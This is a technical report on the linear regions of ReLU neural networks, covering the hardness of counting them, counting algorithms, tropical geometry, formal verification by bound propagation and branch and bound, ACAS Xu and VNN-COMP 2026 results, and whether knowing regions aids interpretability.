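Two networks compute the same function if their difference is zero everywhere, and the difference of two networks with the same number of hidden layers is itself a network with that many hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the cancellation test is therefore a fast check for equality. With two or more, checking equality is coNP-complete. An input where two networks differ is quick to verify, but confirming that they are equal is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. Schlüter and colleagues' comparison of two decision trees takes exponential work in the worst case, and this hardness result means that no fast method can replace it for all networks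 unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

Even estimating the number of regions roughly is NP-hard for networks with three or more hidden layers. To prove this, Stargalla and colleagues cap the bump around each solution with a small pyramid that has 2ⁿ faces, where n is the number of inputs. If the formula has k solutions, the network has exactly 1 + k·2ⁿ linear regions. The example above has one solution and two inputs, so it gives 5 regions, which are the four faces of a pyramid at (0, 1) and the flat area around it.

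A formula without solutions gives a network with one region, and a formula with any solution gives a network with at least 2ⁿ + 1. Suppose a method always returns a number between ρR and R for a network with R regions. If ρ is larger than (2ⁿ + 1)⁻¹, the method can tell the two cases apart, which is an NP-hard problem. This holds even if the method can undercount by a factor of almost 2ⁿ + 1, which is about 10²³⁶ for 784 inputs.

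For two hidden layers, they prove a slightly weaker result by running k copies of the first network side by side on separate inputs. The combined network has one linear region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^k regions if it has a solution. For example, approximating the count to within a factor of 2^(n^0.99) is still NP-hard.

They also prove a lower bound on the running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used but unproven hypothesis is that no method solves SAT with n variables and three entries per clause in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it is true, no method can count the linear regions of every network with two or more hidden layers in time 2^o(n), where n is now the number of inputs.

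The problem is much easier when a network has few inputs. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the upper bounds imply that the number of regions grows at most polynomially with the width of the layers, so a program can list them all in polynomial time. But the exponent grows with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this growth is hard to avoid because, under another standard assumption, a 2026 result by Froese and colleagues rules out any method whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size times a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

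### Which definition each result covers

The hardness results for deeper networks apply to the four definitions that depend only on the function, including this report's "linear regions", but not to activation regions.

| Question | Activation regions, with or without thin ones | Linear regions | Convex, closed connected and affine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one, with one hidden layer? | easy | easy | easy |
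| More than one, with two hidden layers? | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact number, with one hidden layer | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Rough number, with two or more hidden layers | no result | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Exact number in polynomial space, at any depth | yes | not shown | shown for affine regions only |

The polynomial-space algorithm for activation regions uses linear programming to check each of the 2^N patterns of a network with N units, and adds 1 to a counter for each feasible one. For the running example, the counter needs only 97 binary digits, but at a billion patterns per second, the program would take about 2.5 trillion years.

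Affine regions are harder to count in limited memory, because many patterns can share one affine function and a list of the functions found so far could be exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues prove a limit on how many digits the coefficients of these functions can have. Their algorithm goes through every affine function within that limit and searches the patterns for one that produces it. This is even slower, and serves only to prove that the count doesn't require storing such a list. For linear regions, exponential-time algorithms exist. For convex regions, nobody knows whether any algorithm is certain to finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space into convex pieces.

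All of these are worst-case results. Stargalla and colleagues note that networks trained by gradient descent seem to have fewer regions, and that this might allow faster algorithms. Some questions that are hard in the worst case are trivial for trained networks. For example, two inputs with different gradients prove that a network has more than one linear region, and almost any two inputs have different gradients. Hanin and Rolnick's N^n₀/n₀! also gives a rough count instantly, but the count isn't guaranteed to be accurate for any particular network.

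### Splitting regions one unit at a time

Stargalla and colleagues cite more than a dozen algorithms for listing or counting regions exactly. The most direct approach, which Hanin and Rolnick used in the plane, adds one unit at a time and cuts the existing regions along its border. Böing and colleagues' search for feasible paths is closely related, and took 15 hours for 38 ReLUs.

Wang's algorithm stores each region as a list of linear inequalities and an affine function. It uses linear programming to discard empty regions and redundant inequalities. Different machines can process different regions at the same time, but when Wang ran the algorithm on a cluster, it could "barely be finished within a reasonable amount of time" for networks with fewer than 20 units trained on MNIST.

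Wang used the algorithm to compare shallow and deep networks with 7 inputs and 10 hidden units. The first column below shows the average count for 5,000 networks with random weights. The second shows the average for 30 networks that had learned to tell two interleaved spirals apart with 90% to 99% accuracy.

| Units in each hidden layer | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 648 | 564 |
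| 7, 3 | 617 | 547 |
| 5, 5 | 297 | 268 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 182 | 225 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 109 | 123 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 31 | 28 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 15 |

The hyperplane formula gives 968 regions for a single layer of 10 units. Depth reduces this count sharply, and training does little to raise it. One reason is that units in narrow networks often never turn on. A unit is off for every input if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative, because the previous layer's outputs are never negative. With random signs and two units in the previous layer, this happens with probability 1/8. If both units in a layer are off for every input, the network's output is constant.

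The shallow networks also have more weights. The 8, 2 arrangement has 74, while five layers of two have 32. To check whether this explains the difference, Wang compared networks with one input and equal numbers of weights and biases. A single layer of 2n units still had far more regions than n layers of two. Wang also proved that, for suitable random weights, two layers of n units have more linear regions on average than n layers of two if n is at least 9 and there are at least n inputs.

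This shows that "deeper networks have more regions" is false for typical small networks. The result is consistent with the folding constructions, which concern the best possible weights.

The trained counts are less informative than they look, because Wang counts regions in the whole seven-dimensional input space, including any that contain no possible input. The seven inputs in the spiral task are x, y, x², y², xy, sin x and sin y, so all possible inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface in that space.

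### Walking from region to region

Another algorithm starts from any input and explores outward. The input's activation pattern gives one linear inequality per unit, but usually only some of them form the region's boundary. The algorithm tests each inequality by relaxing it slightly and using linear programming to check whether the region gets bigger. If it does, the inequality forms part of the boundary, and flipping that unit's digit gives the activation pattern of the region on the other side. The algorithm adds each new region to a queue and repeats these steps for every region in the queue until none are left.

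*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* uses this search to list every activation region of networks trained to separate three clusters of random points. The largest networks had 5 inputs and four layers of 16 units, and averaged 5.03 million regions. A search that solves one linear program per unit for each region would solve about 320 million linear programs for a network of this size.

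These counts also test Hanin and Rolnick's estimate N^n₀/n₀! for trained networks in more than two dimensions. All the layers in this table have 16 units.

| Hidden layers | 4 inputs, counted | 4 inputs, estimate | 5 inputs, counted | 5 inputs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 6,885 | 8,738 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 269,000 | 279,620 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 221,184 | 1,780,000 | 2,123,366 |
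| 4 | 624,000 | 699,051 | 5,030,000 | 8,947,849 |

The estimate is always within a factor of 1.8 of the actual count. Montúfar's 2017 upper bound for the largest network is about 2 × 10¹⁵, more than 400 million times the actual count. The estimate's accuracy supports the view that trained networks stay close to the random estimate, although separating three clusters is an easy task that may not need many regions.

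Rounding errors can make the search miss a region. For a single layer of 16 units with 5 inputs, the formula gives exactly 6,885 regions, but the average count was 6,884.87, so at least one search must have missed a region.

The search became impractical at 128 units. For a network of that size with 8 inputs, which predicts house prices in California, it stopped after 8 million regions. The estimate N^n₀/n₀! gives about 1.8 trillion regions for this network, so the search probably found only about one in 220,000. It also stopped at 8 million when applied to just the last two layers of a network trained on CIFAR10 images, which receive 10 numbers from the earlier layers. The search did finish for the last three layers of an MNIST network, which have 8 units each and receive 5 numbers. Listing the regions of the final layers shows how those layers process their own input, not how the whole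 network processes an image.

A partial search can still be useful when there are too many regions to visit, because finding a region and its neighbours takes little compute and any region can be reached from any other fairly quickly. For networks without exact coincidences, the paper proves that a region has at most 2n₀ neighbours on average, where n₀ is the number of inputs, regardless of width and depth. For an MNIST network, that is 1,568. The paper also proves an upper bound on the number of borders that must be crossed to get from any region to any other, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In the largest networks it listed completely, the shortest route between two regions crossed at most about 71 borders.

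### Counting with an integer-programming solver

Serra and colleagues turned the counting problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers for such programs have improved over decades of use in planning and scheduling. For a unit with preactivation s, the constraints are

s = h − h′, 0 ≤ h ≤ M·z, 0 ≤ h′ ≤ M·(1 − z), z = 0 or 1,

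where M is a constant at least as large as any value that s or −s can take. If z is 1, then h′ must be 0, so h equals s and s cannot be negative. If z is 0, then h must be 0 and s cannot be positive. Either way, h is the unit's output, and the z values of all the units together form an activation pattern.

When s is exactly 0, both values of z satisfy the constraints, which could lead to double counting. The solver therefore also maximises the smallest output among the units with z = 1, and the count includes only patterns where this maximum is positive. The input must stay within fixed limits so that a finite M exists. Images already meet this condition because brightness values have a minimum and a maximum.

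In 2018, Serra and colleagues used this method to get the first exact region counts for networks trained on MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers with 22 units in total, followed by 10 output units, and the researchers trained ten networks for each way of dividing the 22 units. A narrow first layer reduced the number of regions more than a narrow second layer did, as the bottleneck effect predicts.

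On a machine with 40 processors, the median running time was 0.53 for the networks with 1 and 21 units in their two layers, 33,000 for those with 11 and 11, and 240,000 for those with 19 and 3. These times are presumably in seconds, which would make the last one nearly three days. Moving units from one layer to the other can make counting about 450,000 times slower without changing the total number of units.

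*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) replaces the exact count with sampling. Its algorithm, MIPBound, picks a few units at random and adds the constraint that an odd number of them must be on, which removes about half of the patterns. It repeats this until no pattern is left. A network with a million patterns should run out after about 20 constraints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the algorithm is run many times and clearly more than half of the runs still have a pattern left after r constraints, the total is probably greater than 2^(r−1).

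On the same 22-unit networks, MIPBound gave lower bounds that hold with a probability of at least 95%. For networks with many regions, it was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting, and its bounds were similar in order of magnitude to the true counts. For networks with fewer than about 4,096 regions, exact counting could be faster. Constraints on only two units are the fastest but give the weakest bounds. These bounds may still be good enough to compare networks, since they rise and fall much as the stronger ones do.

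The results on approximation don't rule out such a method. They concern linear regions, while MIPBound counts activation patterns. MIPBound also relies on a solver whose worst-case running time can be exponential.

Serra and Ramalingam also tightened the upper bound by using the trained weights to identify units that cannot switch on or off in part of the input space. When one layer had a single unit, this closed 73% or 98% of the gap between the old bound and the true count, depending on which layer. When both layers had at least four units, it closed less than 4%.

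### Tropical geometry

Tropical geometry studies a kind of arithmetic in which the maximum of two numbers takes the place of their sum, and their sum takes the place of their product. ReLU networks fit this arithmetic well, because any of them can be written as the difference of two maxima of affine functions. The function from the six-unit example at the start of this report, max(−y, min(0, −x)), equals

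max(0, −y, x − y) − max(0, x).

Choosing one term from each maximum gives six combinations. For each combination, linear inequalities describe where both chosen terms are the largest in their maximums. The function there is the difference between the two terms.

| Terms chosen | Where both are largest | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| 0 and x | x ≥ 0, y ≥ x | −x |
| −y and 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −y |
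| x − y and x | x ≥ 0, y ≤ x | −y |
| −y and x | half-line | – |
| x − y and 0 | half-line | – |

Four combinations have positive area. Two neighbouring ones have the same function, −y, so merging them leaves the three linear regions. Unlike the network's activation patterns, these pieces do not reflect units that divide a region without changing the function.

*A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes linear regions from such an expression, proves it correct, and provides it as a software library, TropicalNN.jl. The algorithm outputs each region as an explicit union of polyhedra. These regions include their edges but have no whiskers, so there are as many of them as there are linear regions as this report defines them.

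The difficulty is that the expression can become very long. Adding two maxima produces a maximum over all pairs of their terms, so the number of terms can double with every unit. A network with two inputs and a single layer of 96 units has at most 4,657 regions, but if half of the units have positive output weights, each of the two maxima would have up to 2⁴⁸ terms, or about 280 trillion. Most of the terms are redundant, like the x in max(0, x, 2x), which is never larger than both 0 and 2x. Lezeau and colleagues show how to remove many of them, but they describe their computational examples as proofs of concept.

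They also use the expression and a quantity called the Hoffman constant to derive the radius of a ball that meets every linear region. This matters for sampling because a program that samples only near the origin might never reach some regions. But random points within the ball can still miss very small regions.

*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* extends tropical algorithms to networks with any number of skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. Its experiments also use small networks.

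### Restricting the count to a plane

The remaining approach is to leave the network unchanged and list its regions in only part of the input space. SplineCam, a tool that Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and three co-authors published in 2023, computes a network's exact regions on a bounded two-dimensional slice of that space. On the slice, the regions are polygons, and a program can draw them and the lines where the predicted class changes.

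The number of inputs then hardly matters, because a plane meets about N²/2 regions of a random network with N units. For 800 units, the estimate is 320,000 regions, few enough to list easily. For a million units, it is 500 billion, far more than the 5 million regions in the largest complete list described above. A drawing is exact only for the inputs on its plane, and an image even slightly off the plane may belong to a region that the plane never meets.

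### From dozens of units to millions

Complete lists therefore exist for networks with a few dozen units, or somewhat more for networks with only two inputs. Wang notes that even networks for MNIST usually have a few hundred units. Judging by its layer sizes, ResNet18 has about 2.3 million ReLUs when it processes 224-by-224-pixel photographs.

Faster computers would not help much. If a first layer has 784 inputs and its units have independent weights, every pattern occurs. A program that listed one region every microsecond would take 72 minutes for such a layer with 32 units, and about 580,000 years for one with 64. With 300 units, the layer has 2³⁰⁰ regions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

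The regions of such a layer are trivial to count, and a list of their patterns contains no information because it includes every possible string of zeros and ones. The information is in the affine functions, which take far more space to write out than the layer itself. The 32-unit layer has 25,120 weights and biases. With one output, a table of the 784 slopes and one constant for each of its 4,294,967,296 regions would contain about 3.4 trillion numbers, all of which can be computed from those 25,120 and the output weights.

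## Can a network be verified without listing its regions?

Many questions about a network can be answered without listing its regions. The engineers of a collision-avoidance system might need to know that its network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Verification means proving a statement like this for every input in a given set. For most networks of practical interest, that set spans far too many regions to check one by one, so programs called verifiers try to prove the statement for many regions at once.

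### One region is a linear program

Schlüter and Nolte write a verification question as "for all x, if pre(x), then post(N(x))". The precondition describes the set of inputs, and the postcondition describes what the network N must output for them. For example, one can ask whether their seven-unit network from the section on program paths, with inputs a and b, outputs at most 16 whenever 1 ≤ a ≤ 7 and 3 ≤ b ≤ 5.

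The property is easy to check on a single region. If the network's formula there is 3a + 2b − 16, one maximises it subject to the region's inequalities and the limits on a and b. This is a linear program, because the formula is affine and the constraints are linear inequalities. If the maximum is at most 16, the property holds on the region. Otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample. For a classifier, one maximises each wrong class's score minus the right class's score, and checks that every maximum is negative.

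Doing this for every region would answer the question, and Böing and colleagues did so for their network with 38 ReLUs. The only difficulty is the number of linear programs.

### The worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a counterexample to the property being verified exists. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

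Their proof, like the one by Stargalla and colleagues in the previous section, turns a logical formula into a network that gives each false clause a penalty. The formula has a solution if some input makes all the penalties zero.

The proof works only if every input is close to 0 or 1, so it requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε for each input x, where ε is a very small number. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, including ½. If all variables are ½, every clause counts as true, so every formula passes as satisfiable. The proof can be repaired by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, to be zero.

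With this repair, the proof needs only one hidden layer. Verification is therefore hard even for networks with one hidden layer, where it is easy to decide whether there is more than one linear region.

Some verification problems can be solved in practice even though verification is hard in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks with one hidden layer that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing verifiers gave the right answer for all 100.

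### Bounding every unit

A verifier starts by computing a lower and an upper bound on each unit's preactivation over the whole set of inputs. For the lower bound, it multiplies positive weights by the lowest possible incoming values and negative weights by the highest, and adds the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the lowest and highest values. It then uses the bounds for one layer to compute the bounds for the next.

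| Unit | Preactivation | Lowest | Highest | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + 2b | 7 | 17 | on |
| 2 | a − 2b | −9 | 1 | unstable |
| 3 | −a − 2b | −17 | −7 | off |
| 4 | −a + 2b | −1 | 9 | unstable |
| 5 | outputs of units 1 to 4, minus 2 | 5 | 25 | on |
| 6 | output of unit 1, minus 6 | 1 | 11 | on |
| 7 | output of unit 4, minus 6 | −6 | 3 | unstable |

Four of the seven units are stable, which means each is either on for every input in the set or off for every input in the set. The other three may be unstable, since the bounds don't prove them stable. A single pass through the network has therefore reduced the 128 conceivable patterns to 8, without checking whether any of them is feasible.

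The output is minus unit 5 plus three times the sum of units 6 and 7, so the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of −5 + 33 + 9 = 37. This is too loose to prove that the output is at most 16. The bound combines the lowest value of unit 5 with the highest value of unit 6, although both units increase with unit 1 and no input produces both values.

### Relaxing the unstable units

To keep track of such connections, a verifier can leave the stable units as formulas and approximate only the unstable ones. Write r₂, r₄ and r₇ for the outputs of the unstable units. The network's output is then

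2(a + 2b) − r₂ − r₄ + 3r₇ − 16.

If an unstable unit's preactivation s lies between l and u, its output r satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, and r ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the bent graph of the ReLU. Replacing the graph with the triangle is called a relaxation, because it allows some combinations of s and r that the unit cannot produce. All the constraints are now linear, so a single linear program covers the whole input set.

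For unit 7, l is −6, u is 3 and s is r₄ − 6, so the third inequality becomes r₇ ≤ r₄/3. So 3r₇ is at most r₄, and the two cancel. Since r₂ is at least 0, the output is at most 2(a + 2b) − 16, which is at most 18. This bound is much better than 37 but still not enough.

The fastest verifiers usually skip the linear program and pass linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. For any slope α between 0 and 1, r ≥ αs is a valid lower bound on an unstable unit's output, but some slopes give much tighter final bounds than others. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent.

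### Splitting where the bounds are too loose

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit and considers its two states separately. Here it can pick unit 7.

- **Unit 7 is off.** Then r₇ = 0. Since r₂ ≥ 0 and r₄ ≥ −a + 2b, the output is at most 3a + 2b − 16, which is at most 15.
- **Unit 7 is on.** Then r₄ is at least 6, so unit 4 is on. Unit 2 has the opposite preactivation, so it is off. The output is exactly 8b − 34, which is at most 6.

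The output is at most 15 in both cases, so the property holds. Three linear regions with positive area meet the input set, but the proof needed only two cases. The first case covers two regions with different formulas, a + 6b − 16 and 3a + 2b − 16, and one bound is enough for both. Units 2 and 4 remain unstable in this case, and the verifier doesn't have to determine which of them is on.

This method is called branch and bound. If the bound for a case is still too loose, the verifier splits that case on another unit. At worst, it splits on all n unstable units, which gives 2ⁿ cases.

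A verifier can also find counterexamples. If the property had been "at most 14", the first case would have failed. Its bound reaches 15 at the input (7, 5), and the network's actual output there is also 15, so this input is a counterexample. Many tools look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, using the gradient to move the input towards a violation.

When a network has few inputs, splitting the input set can work better than splitting units. If the example's box is cut at a = 4, only unit 7 is unstable in the half where a ≤ 4. According to its developers, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and units for larger ones.

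### What symbolic execution does differently

Symbolic execution also builds a tree of cases, but in its basic form it drops a branch only if no input can follow it. A verifier also drops a branch if the bounds prove the property there, even if the branch contains many feasible paths. The order of the cases also differs. Symbolic execution reaches the if-statement for unit 7 only after handling units 1 to 6, while the proof above starts with unit 7.

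Some of this can also be used in symbolic execution. Schlüter and Nolte describe work that uses abstract interpretation, which tracks sets of possible values instead of exact formulas, to show that whole subtrees are safe and need no exploration. They also introduce partial TADS, decision trees in which some paths stop partway through the network and leave the rest as a black box. Each leaf stores an affine formula for the values computed so far and a pointer to the next line of the program, so a user can extend only the paths that matter for a given question.

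Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting in another way. It gives each ReLU one variable for its preactivation and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs one mismatch at a time by adjusting values in a linear program, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. When a case is contradictory, Reluplex identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

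### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes to choose its advice. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that take up less than three megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five kinds of advice, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

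Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that cover large ranges of encounters. The first is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes each on average.

In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved each of the 45 instances that appear to correspond to this property in under three seconds, excluding startup time. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors. The full benchmark has 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all.

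Even the slow proofs of 2017 were far shorter than a list of regions. For the first property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network on average. For 300 units and five inputs, the estimate N^n₀/n₀! gives about 20 billion regions in the whole input space, though the property covers only part of that space. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to fix the state of all the others.

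### The 2026 competition

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared problems with hardware of equal cost. In 2025, the main track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, 13 tools competed in that track on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

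These are some of the winner's results, with time limits averaged over each benchmark where they varied.

| Benchmark | What the property covers | Size of network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | large ranges of encounters | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | boxes around variants of a sentence | 128 ReLUs | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | small changes to a photograph | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
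| Challenging Certified Training | small changes to a photograph | convolutional, size not given | 6 min | 38 of 60 |
| VGGNet16 | changes to between one pixel and all of them | 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The overall share of 94% is a poor guide to any particular kind of network. Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks have only one hidden layer. Some image benchmarks also exclude problems that a simple method could solve, so 160 out of 200 is not the share of all CIFAR-100 images for which a proof is possible.

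The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. The VGGNet16 network is the largest, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which presumably leaves most units stable. The relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. As with activation regions, the difficulty depends partly on how the network implements its function.

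These proofs are only as reliable as the programs that produce them. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct results. In 2026, the competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

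### How far is the nearest border?

Instead of fixing a set of inputs in advance, one can ask how far an input can move before the predicted class changes. Regions help here, because distances inside a region are easy to compute. If a unit has preactivation s(x) at the input x, the distance to the hyperplane where its formula equals zero is

|s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖.

The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the region's border. The same formula, with s replaced by the difference between two classes' scores, gives the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The smaller of the two is a safe radius, and it is exact if the decision boundary is nearer. Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein published certificates of this kind in 2019.

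Suppose again that the sign of the seven-unit network's output decides between two classes. From the input (4, 3), the nearest border of the region is the line a = 2b, which is 2/√5, or about 0.89, away. The output in this region is 3a + 2b − 16, which equals 2 at (4, 3), so the decision boundary is 2/√13, or about 0.55, away. Because this is closer than the region's border, no smaller change to the input can change the class.

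At (6, 4), the formula is the same but the output is 10. The formula reaches zero at a distance of 2.77, but the certificate guarantees only 0.89, the distance to the region's border. Finding the exact distance at which the network's answer changes requires looking beyond that border. Across the line a = 2b, the formula is a + 6b − 16, which reaches zero at a distance of 14/√37, or about 2.30, so the answer changes closer to (6, 4) than 2.77.

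GeoCert, a method that Matt Jordan and two co-authors published in 2019, automates this search. It starts in the input's own region and explores neighbouring regions in order of their distance from the input. It stops when the nearest decision boundary found so far is closer than every border it has not yet crossed. For (6, 4), it examines three regions. One lies across the line −a + 2b = 6, which is 1.79 from the input, but contains no closer decision boundary.

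This method lists only the regions near one input, but there can still be a great many of them. With 784 inputs, a region can have more than a thousand neighbours, and a large network usually has at least one border very close to any image. Branch and bound avoids this problem because one case can cover many regions.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Another approach changes the network instead of the verifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein added a training penalty that pushes region borders and the decision boundary away from the training inputs. This enlarges the regions around those inputs, and so the safe radius grows.

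Interval bound propagation, another common method, computes the bounds described above during training and penalises the network for the worst output they allow. Training has to keep the bounds narrow to reduce this penalty, and narrow bounds are less likely to have zero between them, so more units are stable.

This reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained by combining interval bounds with ordinary adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. The size of the allowed change is how far each colour value may shift, on a scale from 0 to 255. "Proved" means that the network classifies the image correctly and α,β-CROWN showed within 1,000 seconds that no allowed change alters the result.

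| Images | Network | Allowed change | Correct | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained without such constraints routinely classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for a change of 8 instead of 2 lowers the accuracy by another 26 percentage points but also makes timeouts rarer.

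The wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved robustness for fewer of its images. If all the timed-out problems had ended in proofs, the wide network would have reached 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. It may therefore be the more robust of the two, but the verifier was too slow to show this.

### Small neighbourhoods and written properties

Many of these proofs cover only tiny sets of inputs. Some allow a change of 2 out of 255 in each colour value, which is hard to see. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one photograph also doesn't apply to the next one the camera takes.

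The sets are small partly because larger ones leave more units unstable. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing each input value by up to 0.01 (on the network's own scale) would not alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took more than four hours. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

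However, proofs about larger sets are possible when a network has few inputs. The cersyve benchmark covers the entire bounded state space of control tasks with two to six inputs. Its networks mark some states as safe, and the verifier has to prove that these states meet the safety constraints and that the controller never leads from them to an unsafe state. In 2026, the best tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

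Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues also point out that a network can still give wrong advice between the tested inputs. Reluplex found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

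The other part of the objection is harder to answer, because a proof is only as useful as the property someone wrote down. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property did not account for this.

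For images, it is hard even to write down the set of inputs. No list of inequalities on pixel values describes every photograph of a car 20 metres ahead. One benchmark avoids this problem by joining two networks. The first generates road images from five numbers, including the distance to the car, and the second estimates that distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for whole ranges of the five numbers. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems in 2026, 8 of them with a proof. But these proofs cover only images that the first network can generate, and no verifier can prove that photographs of real roads look like them.

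## Does knowing the regions tell anyone what the network will do?

A verifier can only prove a property that someone can write down, and nobody can do that for photographs of real roads, so engineers test the network instead. Linear regions may not help much with this testing. A few tests inside a region show everything the network does there, but almost every image seems to be in a region of its own.

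### What a few tests prove

Inside a region, each output is an affine function of the n₀ inputs, with n₀ slopes and one constant. Testing the network at n₀ + 1 affinely independent points in the region determines these n₀ + 1 numbers. With two inputs, this means three points that don't lie on one line.

Take the region of the seven-unit network that contains the input (4, 3). Three tests inside it give these outputs:

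- (4, 3) gives 2
- (3, 3) gives −1
- (4, 4) gives 4

Raising a from 3 to 4 adds 3 to the output, and raising b from 3 to 4 adds 2. The constant is therefore 2 − 3·4 − 2·3 = −16. The formula is 3a + 2b − 16, which matches the result of symbolic execution, and no other input in this region needs to be tested.

A test of a program path usually proves much less. Suppose a path should return 2·p but returns p·p. A test with p = 2 passes because both equal 4, but the result is wrong for every other positive p. A path that contains only affine assignments, like those in the shop's program, is as easy to check fully as a region, and two tests with different prices are enough.

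For an MNIST network, the argument requires 785 test images with the same activation pattern. Someone who can read the weights needs only one image, because they can compute the formula from the weights and that image's pattern by matrix multiplication.

But this knowledge covers one region at a time. The first 32 units of an MNIST network with 784 inputs make 2³² regions, and the 60,000 training images fall in at most 60,000 of them, about 0.0014%. Running 785 tests in every region would take 3.4 trillion tests. Most of the input space looks nothing like a digit, so these figures exaggerate the gap in coverage for anyone who cares only about plausible images.

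Plausible images also spread over many regions, though. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) trained four networks on MNIST, the simplest with a single hidden layer of 128 units. They found that fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image, even for simple networks.

This allows a rough estimate of how many regions digits fall into. If digits were equally likely to fall into any of R regions, an image would share its region with at least one of 60,000 others with a probability of about 60,000/R. For this to be below 1%, R must be more than 6 million, and it must be larger still if some regions are more likely than others. The training images therefore fall into at most about 1% of these regions, and a new digit usually lands in a region that contains no training image. The 128-unit network still classified 96%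 of the test images correctly, so what it learned from the training images must carry over from one region to another.

### The decision-tree claim

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests with a prediction at the end of each path. Small ones are popular where people have to justify decisions, because anyone can follow the path that led to a prediction. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that a tree can exactly represent any network with piecewise-linear activations. It concludes that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the view of them as black boxes is obsolete.

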